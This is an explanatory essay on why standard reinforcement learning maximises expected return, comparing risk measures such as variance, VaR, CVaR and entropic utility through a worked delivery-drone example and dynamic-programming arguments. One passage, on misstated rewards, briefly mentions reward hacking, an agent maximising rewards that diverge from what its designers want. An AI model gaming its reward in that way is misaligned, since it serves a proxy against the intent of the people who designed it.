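# Why most reinforcement learning algorithms are risk-neutral, and what follows for safety-critical systems

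## Expected return and what it means to be risk-neutral

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Researchers have applied it to backgammon, Go, robot control, energy storage and driving. Most environments involve chance, so the same behaviour earns different totals on different occasions, and an algorithm needs a rule for comparing one spread of totals with another. Nearly all the standard algorithms compare averages, which makes them risk-neutral in the economists' sense. Using the average does little harm in a board game, but it matters much more when a machine could injure someone.

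### The decision problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard version, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards, a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) and a probability distribution over starting states. The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A modeller can always relax this restriction by including more of the past in the state.

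A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. It may be random, and it may look at the whole history of the run or only at the current state. The policy and the transition probabilities together fix how likely every possible run is. Each run then has a return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and G is a random quantity. Start the same policy twice from the same state and it can produce two quite different returns.

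Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for the discount factor. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run has no end, and it favours rewards that come soon. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the run stops at any given step. Discounting shrinks the penalty for late disasters, which matters for safety. A crash worth −100 that is 100 steps away enters the return as about −37 when γ is 0.99, and as about −0.6 when γ is 0.95. For tasks of known, fixed length, a designer can set γ to 1.

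The value of a state under a policy π is the average return from that state onwards, V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]. Averaging over the starting states as well gives the objective of the whole field in one line:

maximise E[G] over all policies π.

Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, call maximizing expected return the typical objective of risk-neutral reinforcement learning. Murphy describes it as a case of the maximum expected utility principle, which means treating the sum of rewards as the utility.

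The main families of algorithm try to maximize expected return in different ways. Q-learning estimates, for each state and action, the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Policy-gradient methods represent the policy as a function with adjustable parameters, often a neural network, and use sampled runs to shift those parameters in the direction that increases expected return. Actor-critic methods do the same but also learn a value function, the critic, as a baseline for judging how well each action turned out.

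In papers on policy gradients, "variance reduction" means reducing the noise in the estimated gradient. A critic reduces this noise and so speeds up learning, but the resulting policy's return can vary as much as before.

### A drone with two routes

Take a delivery drone at its depot, with a choice of two routes. Route A brings a return of 10 for certain. Route B is shorter and brings 12 with probability 0.99, but with probability 0.01 the drone crashes, and the crash is worth −100. As a Markov decision process this has three states (depot, delivered, crashed), two actions and a single step, so discounting plays no role. The mean return of B is

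0.99 × 12 + 0.01 × (−100) = 11.88 − 1 = 10.88.

A risk-neutral agent therefore takes B and crashes about once in 100 flights. Over 100 flights, the chance of at least one crash is 63%.

The agent takes the crash into account when it chooses route B. In a typical hundred flights, B earns 2 points more than route A on 99 of them, for a gain of 198, and 110 points less on the other. B therefore comes out 88 points ahead, or 0.88 per flight. It has the higher expected return as long as the crash probability is below 2/112, or just under 1.8%. The agent gives the crash no weight beyond its probability times its size, which here is one point.

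All the algorithms above learn to choose B. Q-learning's estimates settle near 10 for A and 10.88 for B, and the agent picks the larger. For a policy-gradient method, let q be the probability of choosing B. The expected return is 10 + 0.88q, so its slope is always 0.88, and training pushes q all the way to 1. The drone therefore never settles on flying B only on some days. Adding a critic changes how fast q rises, but q still reaches 1.

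*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) includes a small driving task with a similar choice. A car can reach its goal by a safe detour or by a short route across three hazardous cells. The short route is better on average, but the car crashes in about 27% of the drives that use it. An agent that maximised expected reward under its best estimate of the probabilities took the short route every time. Such an agent will accept even a crash rate far above the drone's if the rewards make the shortcut better on average.

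### Attitudes to risk

Decision theory classifies attitudes to risk by whether a decision-maker would rather take a gamble or receive its mean for sure. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* defines a decision-maker as risk-averse if she always prefers the sure amount, risk-neutral if she is always indifferent, and risk-seeking if she always prefers the gamble. If a utility function u scores each outcome x, risk aversion means E[u(x)] ≤ u(E[x]) for every gamble. This holds when the curve of u bends downwards, so that each further point of return adds less utility than the one before. When u is a straight line, the two sides are equal and the decision-maker is risk-neutral. For an algorithm, "prefers" only means that its objective gives one policy a higher score than another.

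Suppose the drone has a third route, C, that returns exactly 10.88 on every flight. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between B and C, although the drone sometimes crashes on B and never does on C. A risk-averse agent picks C, and a risk-seeking agent picks B.

That test does not involve route A, so a risk-averse agent need not choose A over B. Choosing A lowers expected return by 0.88 per flight, and a mildly risk-averse agent might not accept that loss in exchange for certainty. How risk-averse an agent must be to prefer A depends on the risk measure, but several common measures rank A above B.

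In everyday speech, people also confuse risk neutrality with a taste for danger. According to the Open University's teaching material, a risk-seeking decision-maker will sacrifice expected value to take on risk, whereas a risk-neutral one takes risks only when the expected value favours them. The drone that flies route B is risk-neutral, not risk-seeking. If the crash probability rose to 2%, it would switch to route A, while a sufficiently risk-seeking agent would still choose B.

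Wang and Chapman (2021) argue in *Risk-averse autonomous systems* that the risk-neutral approach is fundamentally limited because it ignores every feature of the outcome distribution except the average. They contrast it with the worst-case approach, which is based only on the most harmful outcome and has a long and successful record in aerospace. The worst-case approach requires engineers to reliably bound the disturbances a system will meet, and it can produce policies too cautious to use. Risk-averse methods fall between these two approaches.

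*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) demonstrates this indifference to variance in an experiment where an agent has to cross a plane containing a "puddle", a region where rewards vary widely. An ordinary actor-critic agent went straight through the puddle. Two versions with a penalty on variance went round it, and they cut the variance of the return by 40–50% while keeping a comparable mean return. The ordinary agent did not take the steadier route because its objective did not reward lower variance.

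### Four notions that share the word "risk"

Part of the confusion about risk-neutral agents comes from the word "risk". Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* lists five common technical meanings, among them an unwanted event, the probability of such an event, and the statistical expectation of unwanted events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the last of these entered risk analysis with an influential 1975 study of reactor safety and is now the standard meaning in many disciplines. In this sense, an engineer would say that the risk of route B is 0.01 crashes per flight, or one point of loss. A risk-neutral agent already takes that figure fully into account, so it can account for risk in the safety engineer's sense while ignoring it in the sense used in most of the reinforcement learning literature.

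In that literature, risk usually means the randomness of the return when the probabilities are known. The drone's operator knows that gusts bring down 1 flight in 100 on route B, but cannot know which one. More data will not reduce this risk, because the operator already knows the probability.

Model uncertainty, which many authors call epistemic uncertainty, means not knowing the probabilities. The operator has flown route B forty times without a crash and cannot tell whether the true crash rate is zero or 2%. (At 2%, forty clean flights still happen 45% of the time.) Suppose she thinks the two rates equally likely. Her average crash probability is then 1%, and the mean return of her next flight on B is 10.88, exactly as if she knew the rate to be 1%. Over thousands of flights, however, a known rate of 1% gives an average return near 10.88, while the unknown rate gives one near either 12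 or 9.76, and 9.76 is worse than route A. Repeated flights average out luck but don't correct a mistake about the crash rate, although they do expose the mistake, with some crashes along the way.

An agent can be risk-neutral about chance events in its environment but risk-averse about not knowing their probabilities. The framework of Benyamine and colleagues treats the transition probabilities themselves as random. It computes the ordinary expected return for each possible set of probabilities, then applies a measure of risk across the sets. Robust Markov decision processes, which plan for the worst model in a plausible set, are a special case. Such an agent still averages over chance events such as gusts of wind, and is cautious only about the operator's ignorance of the probabilities.

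The driving task of Löhr and colleagues separates the two notions experimentally. One agent maximised the mean. A second minimised conditional value at risk, an average over only the worst outcomes, but relied on a single best estimate of each crash probability. As long as it had no recorded crashes in the hazardous cells, it estimated their crash probability as zero, so its average included no bad outcomes and it drove straight in. A third agent used the same measure of risk with a range of plausible crash probabilities for each cell, and it never crashed, however few observations it had. The design somewhat favours this third agent, since the poorly sampled cells are the dangerous ones and avoiding unfamiliar cells therefore does little harm to its performance. But the second agent's failure does not depend on that, and it is the more instructive result because it shows that risk aversion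 gives no protection against a risk that the model leaves out.

The two notions are easy to confuse because remedies for one often help with the other. Noorani and colleagues trained an actor-critic agent to balance a pole of length 0.5, then tested it on lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The risk-neutral version performed markedly worse as the length changed, because of a fault in the model rather than bad luck. They propose an objective that penalises variable returns and show that maximising it is equivalent to preparing for the worst among models close to the one used in training.

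A misstated reward is a different fault. The agent may know every probability and still do the wrong thing because the rewards it maximises do not match what its designers want, a problem Murphy discusses under the name of reward hacking. In the drone example, the operator has entered a crash as −100, the price of the aircraft, when the harm to people below would make it −1,000. With the correct figure, the mean of route B drops to 1.88 and a risk-neutral agent takes route A. Any crash value below −188 reverses the choice. Some behaviour that looks dangerously indifferent to risk is therefore the result of a misstated reward, and correcting the reward fixes it. But if −100 does cover all the harm from a crash and the operator still dislikes the gamble, the reward needs no correction, and she is objecting to the use of the average.

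Safety, finally, concerns which states the system enters. Wang and Chapman describe systems with safety goals as ones that should avoid particular regions of their state space. Vehicles must not collide, for example, and a storm-water network must not overflow. If the drone is forbidden to fly over a school, a route across the playground breaks that rule on every flight, including those that land on time and earn the full 12 points. A safe route can still have a very uncertain return, for instance because headwinds make some deliveries late, and an unsafe route can be perfectly predictable. Expected return reflects a forbidden state only if somebody has attached a penalty to it, and even then a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty.

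## Measures of risk: variance, quantiles, tail averages and exponential utility

A risk measure is a function that turns a distribution of returns into a single score. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, count both the mean and the worst possible outcome as risk measures. A designer who does not want to rank the drone's routes by average return needs a risk measure other than the mean.

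Conventions vary between authors. Robotics papers usually score costs, so higher is worse. For returns, the signs flip and the dangerous tail is on the left. Some authors write "level 95%" for what others call "level 5%". Below, X is the return, higher scores are better, and a smaller α means more caution.

### Variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, Var(X) = E[(X − E[X])²], and the standard deviation is its square root. Route A always returns 10, so its variance is zero. On route B a successful delivery lies 1.12 above the mean of 10.88 and a crash lies 110.88 below it:

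Var(B) = 0.99 × 1.12² + 0.01 × 110.88² = 1.24 + 122.94 ≈ 124.2.

Route B's return has a standard deviation of about 11.1. Variance doesn't measure whether returns are high or low, so the usual objective subtracts a multiple of it from the mean, E[X] − c × Var(X). Route A then scores 10 and route B scores 10.88 − 124.2c, so A scores higher when c exceeds about 0.0071.

Variance penalises unusually good outcomes as much as unusually bad ones. Wang and Chapman give the example of flood control, where unusually low water is no problem but still adds to the variance. A heavy penalty on variance can also produce absurd rankings. With c = 1, route B scores 10.88 − 124.2 = −113.3. A drone that crashed on every flight would have a mean of −100 and no variance, so it would score −100 and rank above route B.

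Majumdar and Pavone give a milder example of the same fault. Four disturbances are equally likely, and one controller incurs costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 while another incurs 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75 and the second's is 3.44, so a robot that minimised this sum would choose the second.

### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile of the return:

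VaR_α(X) = the largest t such that P(X ≥ t) ≥ 1 − α.

Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, interprets VaR at level α as the best lower bound on the return that holds with confidence 1 − α. Route B returns at least 12 on 99% of flights, which is more than the 95% that α = 5% requires, so its VaR at 5% is 12, compared with 10 for Route A. VaR therefore ranks Route B, the dangerous route, higher, and by a wider margin than the mean does.

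The crash does not enter the calculation, because it is rarer than 5%. Route B's VaR would still be 12 if a crash lost a million points. If the designer set α below 1%, the VaR would drop to −100. In effect, VaR depends on how often something bad happens, not on how bad it is. Requiring VaR to stay above a threshold amounts to limiting the probability that the return falls below it, which engineers call a chance constraint. Majumdar and Pavone consider such limits suitable for yes-or-no events such as hitting an obstacle, but not where the severity of the outcome varies.

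### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst α fraction of outcomes. For route B, the worst 5% of flights consist of all the crashes, which make up 1%, and another 4% that went normally:

CVaR at 5% = (0.01 × (−100) + 0.04 × 12) / 0.05 = −0.52 / 0.05 = −10.4.

Route A scores 10 again, so CVaR ranks it well above B. The general formula is

CVaR_α(X) = max over z of { z − (1/α) × E[max(z − X, 0)] },

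and VaR is always a maximising z. Setting z = 12 gives 12 − 20 × (0.01 × 112) = 12 − 22.4 = −10.4, as before.

Many texts define CVaR more simply, as the mean of the outcomes at or below VaR. Petrik warns that this definition is wrong when outcomes are discrete. In the drone example, every outcome of route B is at or below the VaR of 12, so the simpler definition gives 10.88, the ordinary mean. A programmer who used it would believe the agent was averse to crashes when it was risk-neutral.

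For any α of 1% or more, the CVaR of route B is 12 − 1.12/α. This equals the mean when α is 100% and falls to −100 when α is 1%. The two routes tie at α = 56%, and A has the higher CVaR at every level below that.

### Exponential utility and the worst case

The entropic risk measure applies an exponential utility to the return, averages it, and converts the result back into points:

Ent_λ(X) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)], with λ < 0 for a risk-averse agent.

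The score is the certain return that the agent would rate as highly as the gamble. It is 10 for route A at any λ. For route B at λ = −0.01,

E[exp(λX)] = 0.99 × e^(−0.12) + 0.01 × e^1 = 0.878 + 0.027 = 0.905,

whose logarithm is −0.0996, and dividing by −0.01 gives 9.96. At λ = −0.1,

E[exp(λX)] = 0.99 × e^(−1.2) + 0.01 × e^10 = 0.30 + 220.26 = 220.56,

whose logarithm is 5.396, so the score is about −54. The crash supplies nearly all of that sum despite its probability of 1%. The routes tie near λ = −0.0097.

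When λ is close to zero, the measure is roughly the mean plus λ/2 times the variance, as Wang and Chapman note. The approximation is poor when the main danger is a rare, large loss. For route B at λ = −0.1, it gives 4.7, but the true value is −54.

CVaR and the entropic measure also treat losses within the tail differently. Suppose a redesign halves the drone's crash rate to 0.5% but makes each crash worth −212. The mean is still 10.88, and CVaR at 5% is still −10.4 because it weights all outcomes in the worst 5% equally. The entropic score at λ = −0.01 drops from 9.96 to 7.89. If an operator regards one huge accident as worse than two half its size, CVaR does not reflect that preference, at least at levels wide enough to include all the crashes.

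A related measure, entropic value at risk (EVaR), uses a level α like CVaR but builds on the exponential:

EVaR_α(X) = max over λ < 0 of { Ent_λ(X) − (1/λ) log α }.

At the same α, it is never above CVaR, which is never above VaR. For route B at 5%, it is about −74.

The most cautious measure is the worst case, the lowest return that can occur, which is 10 for route A and −100 for route B. It does not depend on how likely that return is, so if route A had even a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash, both routes would score −100. Majumdar and Pavone remark that an autonomous car whose only goal was never to crash would stay in the garage.

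| Measure | Route A | Route B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10.88 | B |
| Mean − 0.01 × variance | 10 | 9.64 | A |
| VaR at 5% | 10 | 12 | B |
| CVaR at 5% | 10 | −10.4 | A |
| Entropic, λ = −0.01 | 10 | 9.96 | A |
| Entropic, λ = −0.1 | 10 | −54 | A |
| EVaR at 5% | 10 | −74 | A |
| Worst case | 10 | −100 | A |

### Coherent risk measures

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that any sensible measure of financial risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. Majumdar and Pavone applied the idea to robots. They imagine a government agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs, and ask how a reasonable agency would set the deposit. We write ρ(X) for the score a measure gives to a return X.

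Monotonicity requires that ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y) whenever X is at least as high as Y in every outcome. Engineers want this property because a controller that does at least as well as another in all weather should never be ranked below it. The mean-variance objective violates monotonicity when it ranks the drone that always crashes above route B.

Translation invariance means that ρ(X + k) = ρ(X) + k for any constant k. If every flight incurs a landing fee of one point, every route's score should drop by one point and the ranking should not change. The property also keeps scores in the units of the return, so the engineer can read a score of −10.4 as 10.4 points below break-even.

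Positive homogeneity, ρ(kX) = kρ(X) for k ≥ 0, means that switching from euros to cents multiplies the scores by 100 without changing their ranking. The entropic measure lacks this property. At λ = −0.005 it scores route B at 10.50 and ranks it above A. If all the rewards are doubled and λ stays the same, route B scores 19.91 and route A scores 20, so A ranks higher. Petrik gives this dependence on the reward scale as one reason why the measure is often impractical. An engineer who changes currency has to remember to rescale λ to compensate. When the stakes themselves grow, however, it is reasonable for caution to grow with them, because a firm that can absorb a loss of 100 may not survive a loss of 10,000.

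Concavity concerns mixtures. For any weight w between 0 and 1,

ρ(wX + (1 − w)Y) ≥ wρ(X) + (1 − w)ρ(Y).

Splitting a job between two systems should never score below the weighted average of their separate scores, because one may work when the other fails. This property, called concavity, also makes a measure easier to optimise. Artzner and colleagues use subadditivity instead, which says that the risk of two positions together is no more than the sum of their separate risks. The two conditions are equivalent given positive homogeneity.

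VaR fails this test in the drone example. One drone on route B has a VaR at 5% of 12. If six independent drones share the work, the chance of at least one crash is 5.9%, just above the 5% cut-off, so the VaR of their average return falls to −6.7. An operator who followed VaR would therefore give the whole job to a single drone. CVaR at 5% improves from −10.4 to −7.2 when six drones share the job, reflecting the benefit of spreading risk.

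| Measure | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Concavity | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean − c × variance | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| EVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

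These entries agree with Petrik's tutorial, which has no row for variance. The mean-variance objective is translation invariant, although Majumdar and Pavone say it is not. Adding a constant raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged, so the combined score shifts by the same constant, while variance alone does not.

Coherence is a weak requirement that both the mean and the worst case meet, so it doesn't determine how cautious a designer should be. It also doesn't determine which measures satisfy a Bellman equation, since the entropic measure satisfies one without being coherent. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that the argument about spreading risk applies everywhere. For example, a humanoid robot's score may add a penalty for leaning to a penalty for looking away from its target. The robot cannot do one task without the other, so comparing the joint score with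 the separate ones has no clear meaning.

### CVaR as a mean under altered probabilities

CVaR has a second, equivalent definition, its dual form:

CVaR_α(X) = the lowest value of E_Q[X] over all distributions Q in which no outcome has more than 1/α times its original probability.

At α = 5% the multiplier is 20. For route B, the lowest mean comes from raising the crash probability as far as the rule allows, from 1% to 20%, and lowering the probability of a delivery to 80%:

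0.20 × (−100) + 0.80 × 12 = −20 + 9.6 = −10.4.

So an agent that maximises CVaR at 5% chooses between these two routes as if it were risk-neutral and believed that one in five flights on route B crashed. This also explains the tie at 56%, because dividing the 1% crash rate by 0.56 gives 2/112, the rate at which a risk-neutral agent switches to route A.

*Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) states that every coherent measure is the worst mean (for costs, the highest) over some set of probability distributions. The set contains only the original distribution when the measure is the mean, and every possible reweighting of the outcomes when it is the worst case. This is why researchers also use coherent measures to protect against errors in a model. But reweighting cannot add an outcome that had zero probability in the original distribution, so CVaR did not protect the agent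 with no crashes on record in Löhr and colleagues' driving task.

### Who sets the level, and on what grounds

In most research papers, whoever designs the experiment picks α or λ. Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019) complain in *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning* that, in most earlier work, researchers assumed an arbitrary risk function without knowing whether it suited the problem. Their counterexample is a gambler who wins or loses a dollar on each fair bet and stops at zero. They define risk as the chance of bankruptcy within the next k bets. A gambler with two dollars is at high risk, but his return varies little because the game usually ends soon. With more than k dollars he cannot go bankrupt within k bets, yet his return varies most, so a variance penalty would be largest where the risk is zero.

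Di Castro and colleagues say that VaR and CVaR would mislead too. That is less clear, because their claim depends on scoring gains and losses instead of the money the gambler has left. In terms of money left, the poor gambler's worst outcomes are also the lowest. They propose simulating the process and fitting a risk function to the observed chance of bankruptcy. This removes some guesswork, but a person still has to decide that bankruptcy is the event that matters and how large k should be.

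One practical reason to choose a measure is that the people responsible can understand what its parameter means. Wang and Chapman point out that α can be read directly as a fraction of the worst cases, while the parameter of exponential utility can be read only loosely, as a weight on variance, and only when it is near zero. A manager can say whether the average of the worst one in twenty flights is acceptable, but few could say whether λ = −0.01 is.

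The designer could also infer the setting from people's choices. An operator who finds routes A and B equally good has in effect chosen α = 56% or λ = −0.0097. Majumdar and Pavone propose learning a risk measure from how people assess risk in the same kind of task. Acerbi's *Spectral measures of risk* gives a way to translate an investor's subjective risk aversion into a coherent measure and back. These measures include weighted averages of CVaR at several levels, so the designer doesn't have to rely on a single α. In the drone example, route A wins once CVaR at 5% has a weight of just over 4% and the mean has the rest. The weakness of learning from people is that the result reflects the risks they already accept, and people under the flight path may accept less risk than the operator does.

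Majumdar and Pavone think regulators may one day require approved risk measures for robots, and they cite banking as a precedent. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, changed its guidelines on market risk to replace value at risk (VaR) with conditional value at risk (CVaR).

Whoever decides must also say what the return covers, since a level of 5% could refer to the worst 5% of flights or the worst 5% of years. For single flights, route B has a CVaR at 5% of −10.4 and ranks below route A. Over a year of 10,000 independent flights, good and bad luck largely cancel, so the CVaR at 5% of the average return per flight is about 10.65 and B ranks above A. B would then give the operator a fairly predictable profit and about a hundred crashes a year.

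Critics can fairly object that there is no mathematical reason to choose 5% over 1% or 10%. The usual reply is that risk neutrality is also a choice of parameter, α = 100% or λ = 0. Majumdar and Pavone observe that any framework that assigns costs to outcomes requires a choice of risk measure, and they find that where risk matters, the mean is rarely well justified beyond its mathematical convenience. The reply shows that the mean is not a neutral default, but it does not show which other level is right.

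The designer can often avoid choosing an exact level by computing the ranking over a range of levels and seeing where it changes. For a single flight, route A ranks first at every α below 56%, so an operator undecided between 1% and 10% can fly route A without settling on either.

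## Why dynamic programming favours the expectation

After choosing a risk measure, a designer still needs an algorithm to find the policy that scores best on it. For expected return, the standard method is dynamic programming, which solves a multi-step problem by solving the last step first and using that answer to solve the step before. This method relies on an equation that the mean satisfies but most other risk measures do not.

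### The Bellman equation

Let G be the return from state s onwards and G′ the return from the next state s′ onwards, so that G = r + γG′. Suppose the policy takes action a in state s. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so

V(s) = E[r + γG′ | s] = E[r | s] + γE[G′ | s].

This property, the linearity of expectation, holds even when r and G′ are related, as when a rough landing costs points and also leaves the drone damaged for its next flight. The second term follows from the law of total expectation: an overall mean equals the average of the means in the separate cases, weighted by their probabilities. Summing over the possible next states,

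E[G′ | s] = Σ P(s, a, s′) E[G′ | s′] = Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′).

The last step uses the Markov property, since the return from s′ does not depend on how the agent got there. Together the two lines give the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The version for the best policy takes the maximum over actions:

V*(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)].

This version assumes that the best plan for a whole run is also the best plan from every later point in it, which is called the principle of optimality. The principle holds for the mean because probabilities are never negative, so raising the value of a next state cannot lower the value of the current state s. Reward already collected doesn't change which option is best, because it adds the same amount to each. According to *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), the principle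 does not generally hold for risk measures.

Suppose the drone's day begins with a dispatcher, who sends it an easy job that earns 20 for certain on 95% of days and the delivery with the two routes on the other 5%. The algorithm applies the equation backwards, without discounting. It starts with the delivery, where it compares expected returns of 10 and 10.88 and records route B. It then values the start of the day at 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 10.88 = 19.54, without having to reconsider the route.

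### What the equation makes possible

Because V* depends only on the state, a policy that uses only the current state and the number of steps left does as well as any policy that uses the whole history. In a problem with 10 states and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of states, but such a policy is a table with 200 entries.

One backward pass fills in that table. With two actions, each entry requires two sums over ten next states, so the whole pass takes about 4,000 multiplications. Evaluating all the deterministic policies of this kind one by one would take 2²⁰⁰ evaluations, or about 10⁶⁰.

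When runs have no fixed end, the algorithm starts from any guess at the values and applies the equation repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so about 460 passes reduce it to 1% of its original size when γ is 0.99. The resulting policy is also stationary, meaning it takes the same action in the same state at any point in the run.

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can use the equation too. Q-learning computes its target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), from one observed transition. A single target may be far off, but on average it equals the right-hand side of the equation, because the right-hand side is itself an average over next states. The agent can therefore learn after every step.

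### Which other measures work

In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) asked which functions of the return distribution a backward pass can optimise exactly in every Markov decision process with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They proved that the only continuous ones are the mean, the entropic risk measures, and any function that ranks all distributions in the same order as one of these. A function is continuous here if its value changes only a little when a little probability moves a short distance.

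The proof relies on two properties that a backward pass requires. One is independence, which means that if one distribution scores higher than another, mixing both with the same third distribution in the same proportion must not reverse the ranking. Otherwise the best action in one state would depend on what might have happened in other states.

CVaR lacks this property. Once the delivery has come in, the CVaR at 5% is 10 for route A and −10.4 for route B. At the start of the day the ranking is reversed. Days without a delivery all earn 20, so the worst 5% of days are exactly the delivery days. The CVaR at 5% of the day's return is therefore the average over delivery days, which is 10 for route A and 10.88 for route B. An agent maximising the day's CVaR should plan to fly B, but a backward pass that applies CVaR at the depot picks A.

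The translation property requires that adding the same constant, such as the reward already collected, to every outcome of two distributions does not reverse their ranking. Suppose a client pays the drone's operator for the day's total, up to a maximum of 10 points, and she maximises her average pay. On a fresh day, route A earns her 10 and route B averages 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so she prefers A. If the drone has already lost 2 points that day, route A earns her 8. Route B brings the total to 10 after a delivery and −102 after a crash, which averages 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 102 = 8.88, so she prefers B. Her best route therefore depends on the day's earlier rewards, which are not an input to a policy without memory.

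Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a continuous measure with the independence property ranks distributions by the mean of some utility function u. The translation property then requires u(x + c) to rank distributions in the same order as u(x) for every constant c. This happens only if, for each c, u(x + c) is a positive multiple of u(x) plus a constant. The only continuous increasing functions that satisfy this are straight lines and exponentials.

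The restriction to continuous measures excludes the worst case, because even the slightest chance of a crash changes it. A backward pass can still optimise the worst case by replacing the average over next states with the minimum. VaR is not continuous either, but Marthe and colleagues point out that it lacks independence, so it is ruled out anyway. For example, suppose a battery fault loses the drone 200 points on 4.5% of days, whatever the route, and the drone makes its delivery on the rest. Route B's VaR at 5% then falls from 12 to −100 while route A's stays at 10, which reverses their ranking.

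### Why learning the whole distribution does not help

In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns the whole probability distribution of the return for each state and action instead of only its mean. This does not solve the problem in the CVaR example. Even with the complete distributions for routes A and B, the backward pass must discard one route before it reaches the start of the day, where the easy jobs enter the calculation. With CVaR at 5%, it discards B, although B is better for the day as a whole.

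The theorem of Marthe and colleagues allows for full distributions at every state, which no practical program can store exactly in general, so methods that store less cannot do better within the same scheme. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, likewise observe that earlier distributional methods could solve only the problems that classic dynamic programming could. They get past this limit by adding the reward collected so far to the state.

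Calculating a risk measure for a fixed policy is easier than finding the policy that maximises it. Without discounting, squaring G = r + G′ gives G² = r² + 2rG′ + G′², so a backward pass that carries the mean and the mean square of the return at each state gives the variance exactly. Nobody has found a comparable finite set of numbers for CVaR, but a learned distribution can approximate it. Marthe and colleagues tested this on a chain of 70 steps, where each step gave a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and stored every distribution as 1,000 quantiles. The error in CVaR grew with the square of the number of steps, as their theory predicted. Distributional learning can therefore help an engineer measure the tail risk of an existing policy, but it does not let a backward pass find the policy with the lowest tail risk.

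### Exponential utility without discounting

The entropic measure has both properties because an exponential turns sums into products. For a fixed reward r,

E[exp(λ(r + G′))] = exp(λr) × E[exp(λG′)].

The reward already collected becomes a positive factor common to all options, so it cannot change their order. What remains is an ordinary mean, to which the law of total expectation applies. Marthe and colleagues credit the resulting equation to Howard and Matheson, who published it in 1972:

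Q(s, a) = Ent_λ(R(s, a)) + (1/λ) log Σ P(s, a, s′) exp(λ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)).

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. This reward may be random, and the first term of the equation is its entropic score. As λ tends to 0, the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation.

In the drone example with λ = −0.01, the backward pass gives route A a value of 10 and route B a value of 9.96, so it selects A. At the start of the day, a plan to fly A scores 19.476 and a plan to fly B scores 19.473, so A is still better. The agent therefore has no reason to change its plan between morning and take-off, whereas with CVaR it would.

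For a normally distributed return with mean μ and variance σ², the entropic score is exactly μ + λσ²/2. Marthe and colleagues mistakenly omit the factor of one half in an illustration, but this does not affect their theorem.

An agent can also learn the exponential version from single transitions. Marthe and colleagues describe a "lesser known" form of Q-learning that Borkar proposed in 2002. It averages the exponentials of the usual targets and then converts the result back into points:

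new Q(s, a) = (1/λ) log[(1 − η) exp(λQ(s, a)) + η exp(λ(r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)))],

where η is the step size. So without discounting, exponential utility offers every advantage that made the mean attractive: a policy without memory, a single backward pass, and learning one step at a time.

### What discounting changes

Discounting removes much of this convenience. With a discount factor, the entropic score of a run that begins with a fixed reward r is

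Ent_λ(r + γG′) = r + γ Ent_λγ(G′).

Discounting by γ changes the entropic measure's risk parameter from λ to λγ at the next step, to λγ² at the step after that, and so on, so no single value function satisfies the Bellman equation at every step. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost*, a 2012 paper, describes the entropic measure as time-consistent only without discounting.

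Dynamic programming still works if the algorithm keeps track of the changing coefficient. *Risk-Sensitive Dividend Problems* (2013), which models an insurer's payments to its shareholders, does this by adding the coefficient to the state. But the best action then depends on the time step. Suppose the drone makes one delivery per step, with γ = 0.99 and λ = −0.01, and the operator replaces every crashed drone immediately. The two routes are equally good when the coefficient is about −0.00966. The coefficient is −0.00970 on the fourth flight and −0.00961 on the fifth, so the agent flies route A four times and route B from then on, even though the routes and the odds stay the same.

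Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, study this effect in general. They find that the best policy usually changes over time, although it may eventually become fixed, as the drone's does from its fifth flight. This gradual loss of caution is hard to defend in a safety-critical system, because discounting already shrinks the penalty for a late crash and the agent also becomes less risk-averse.

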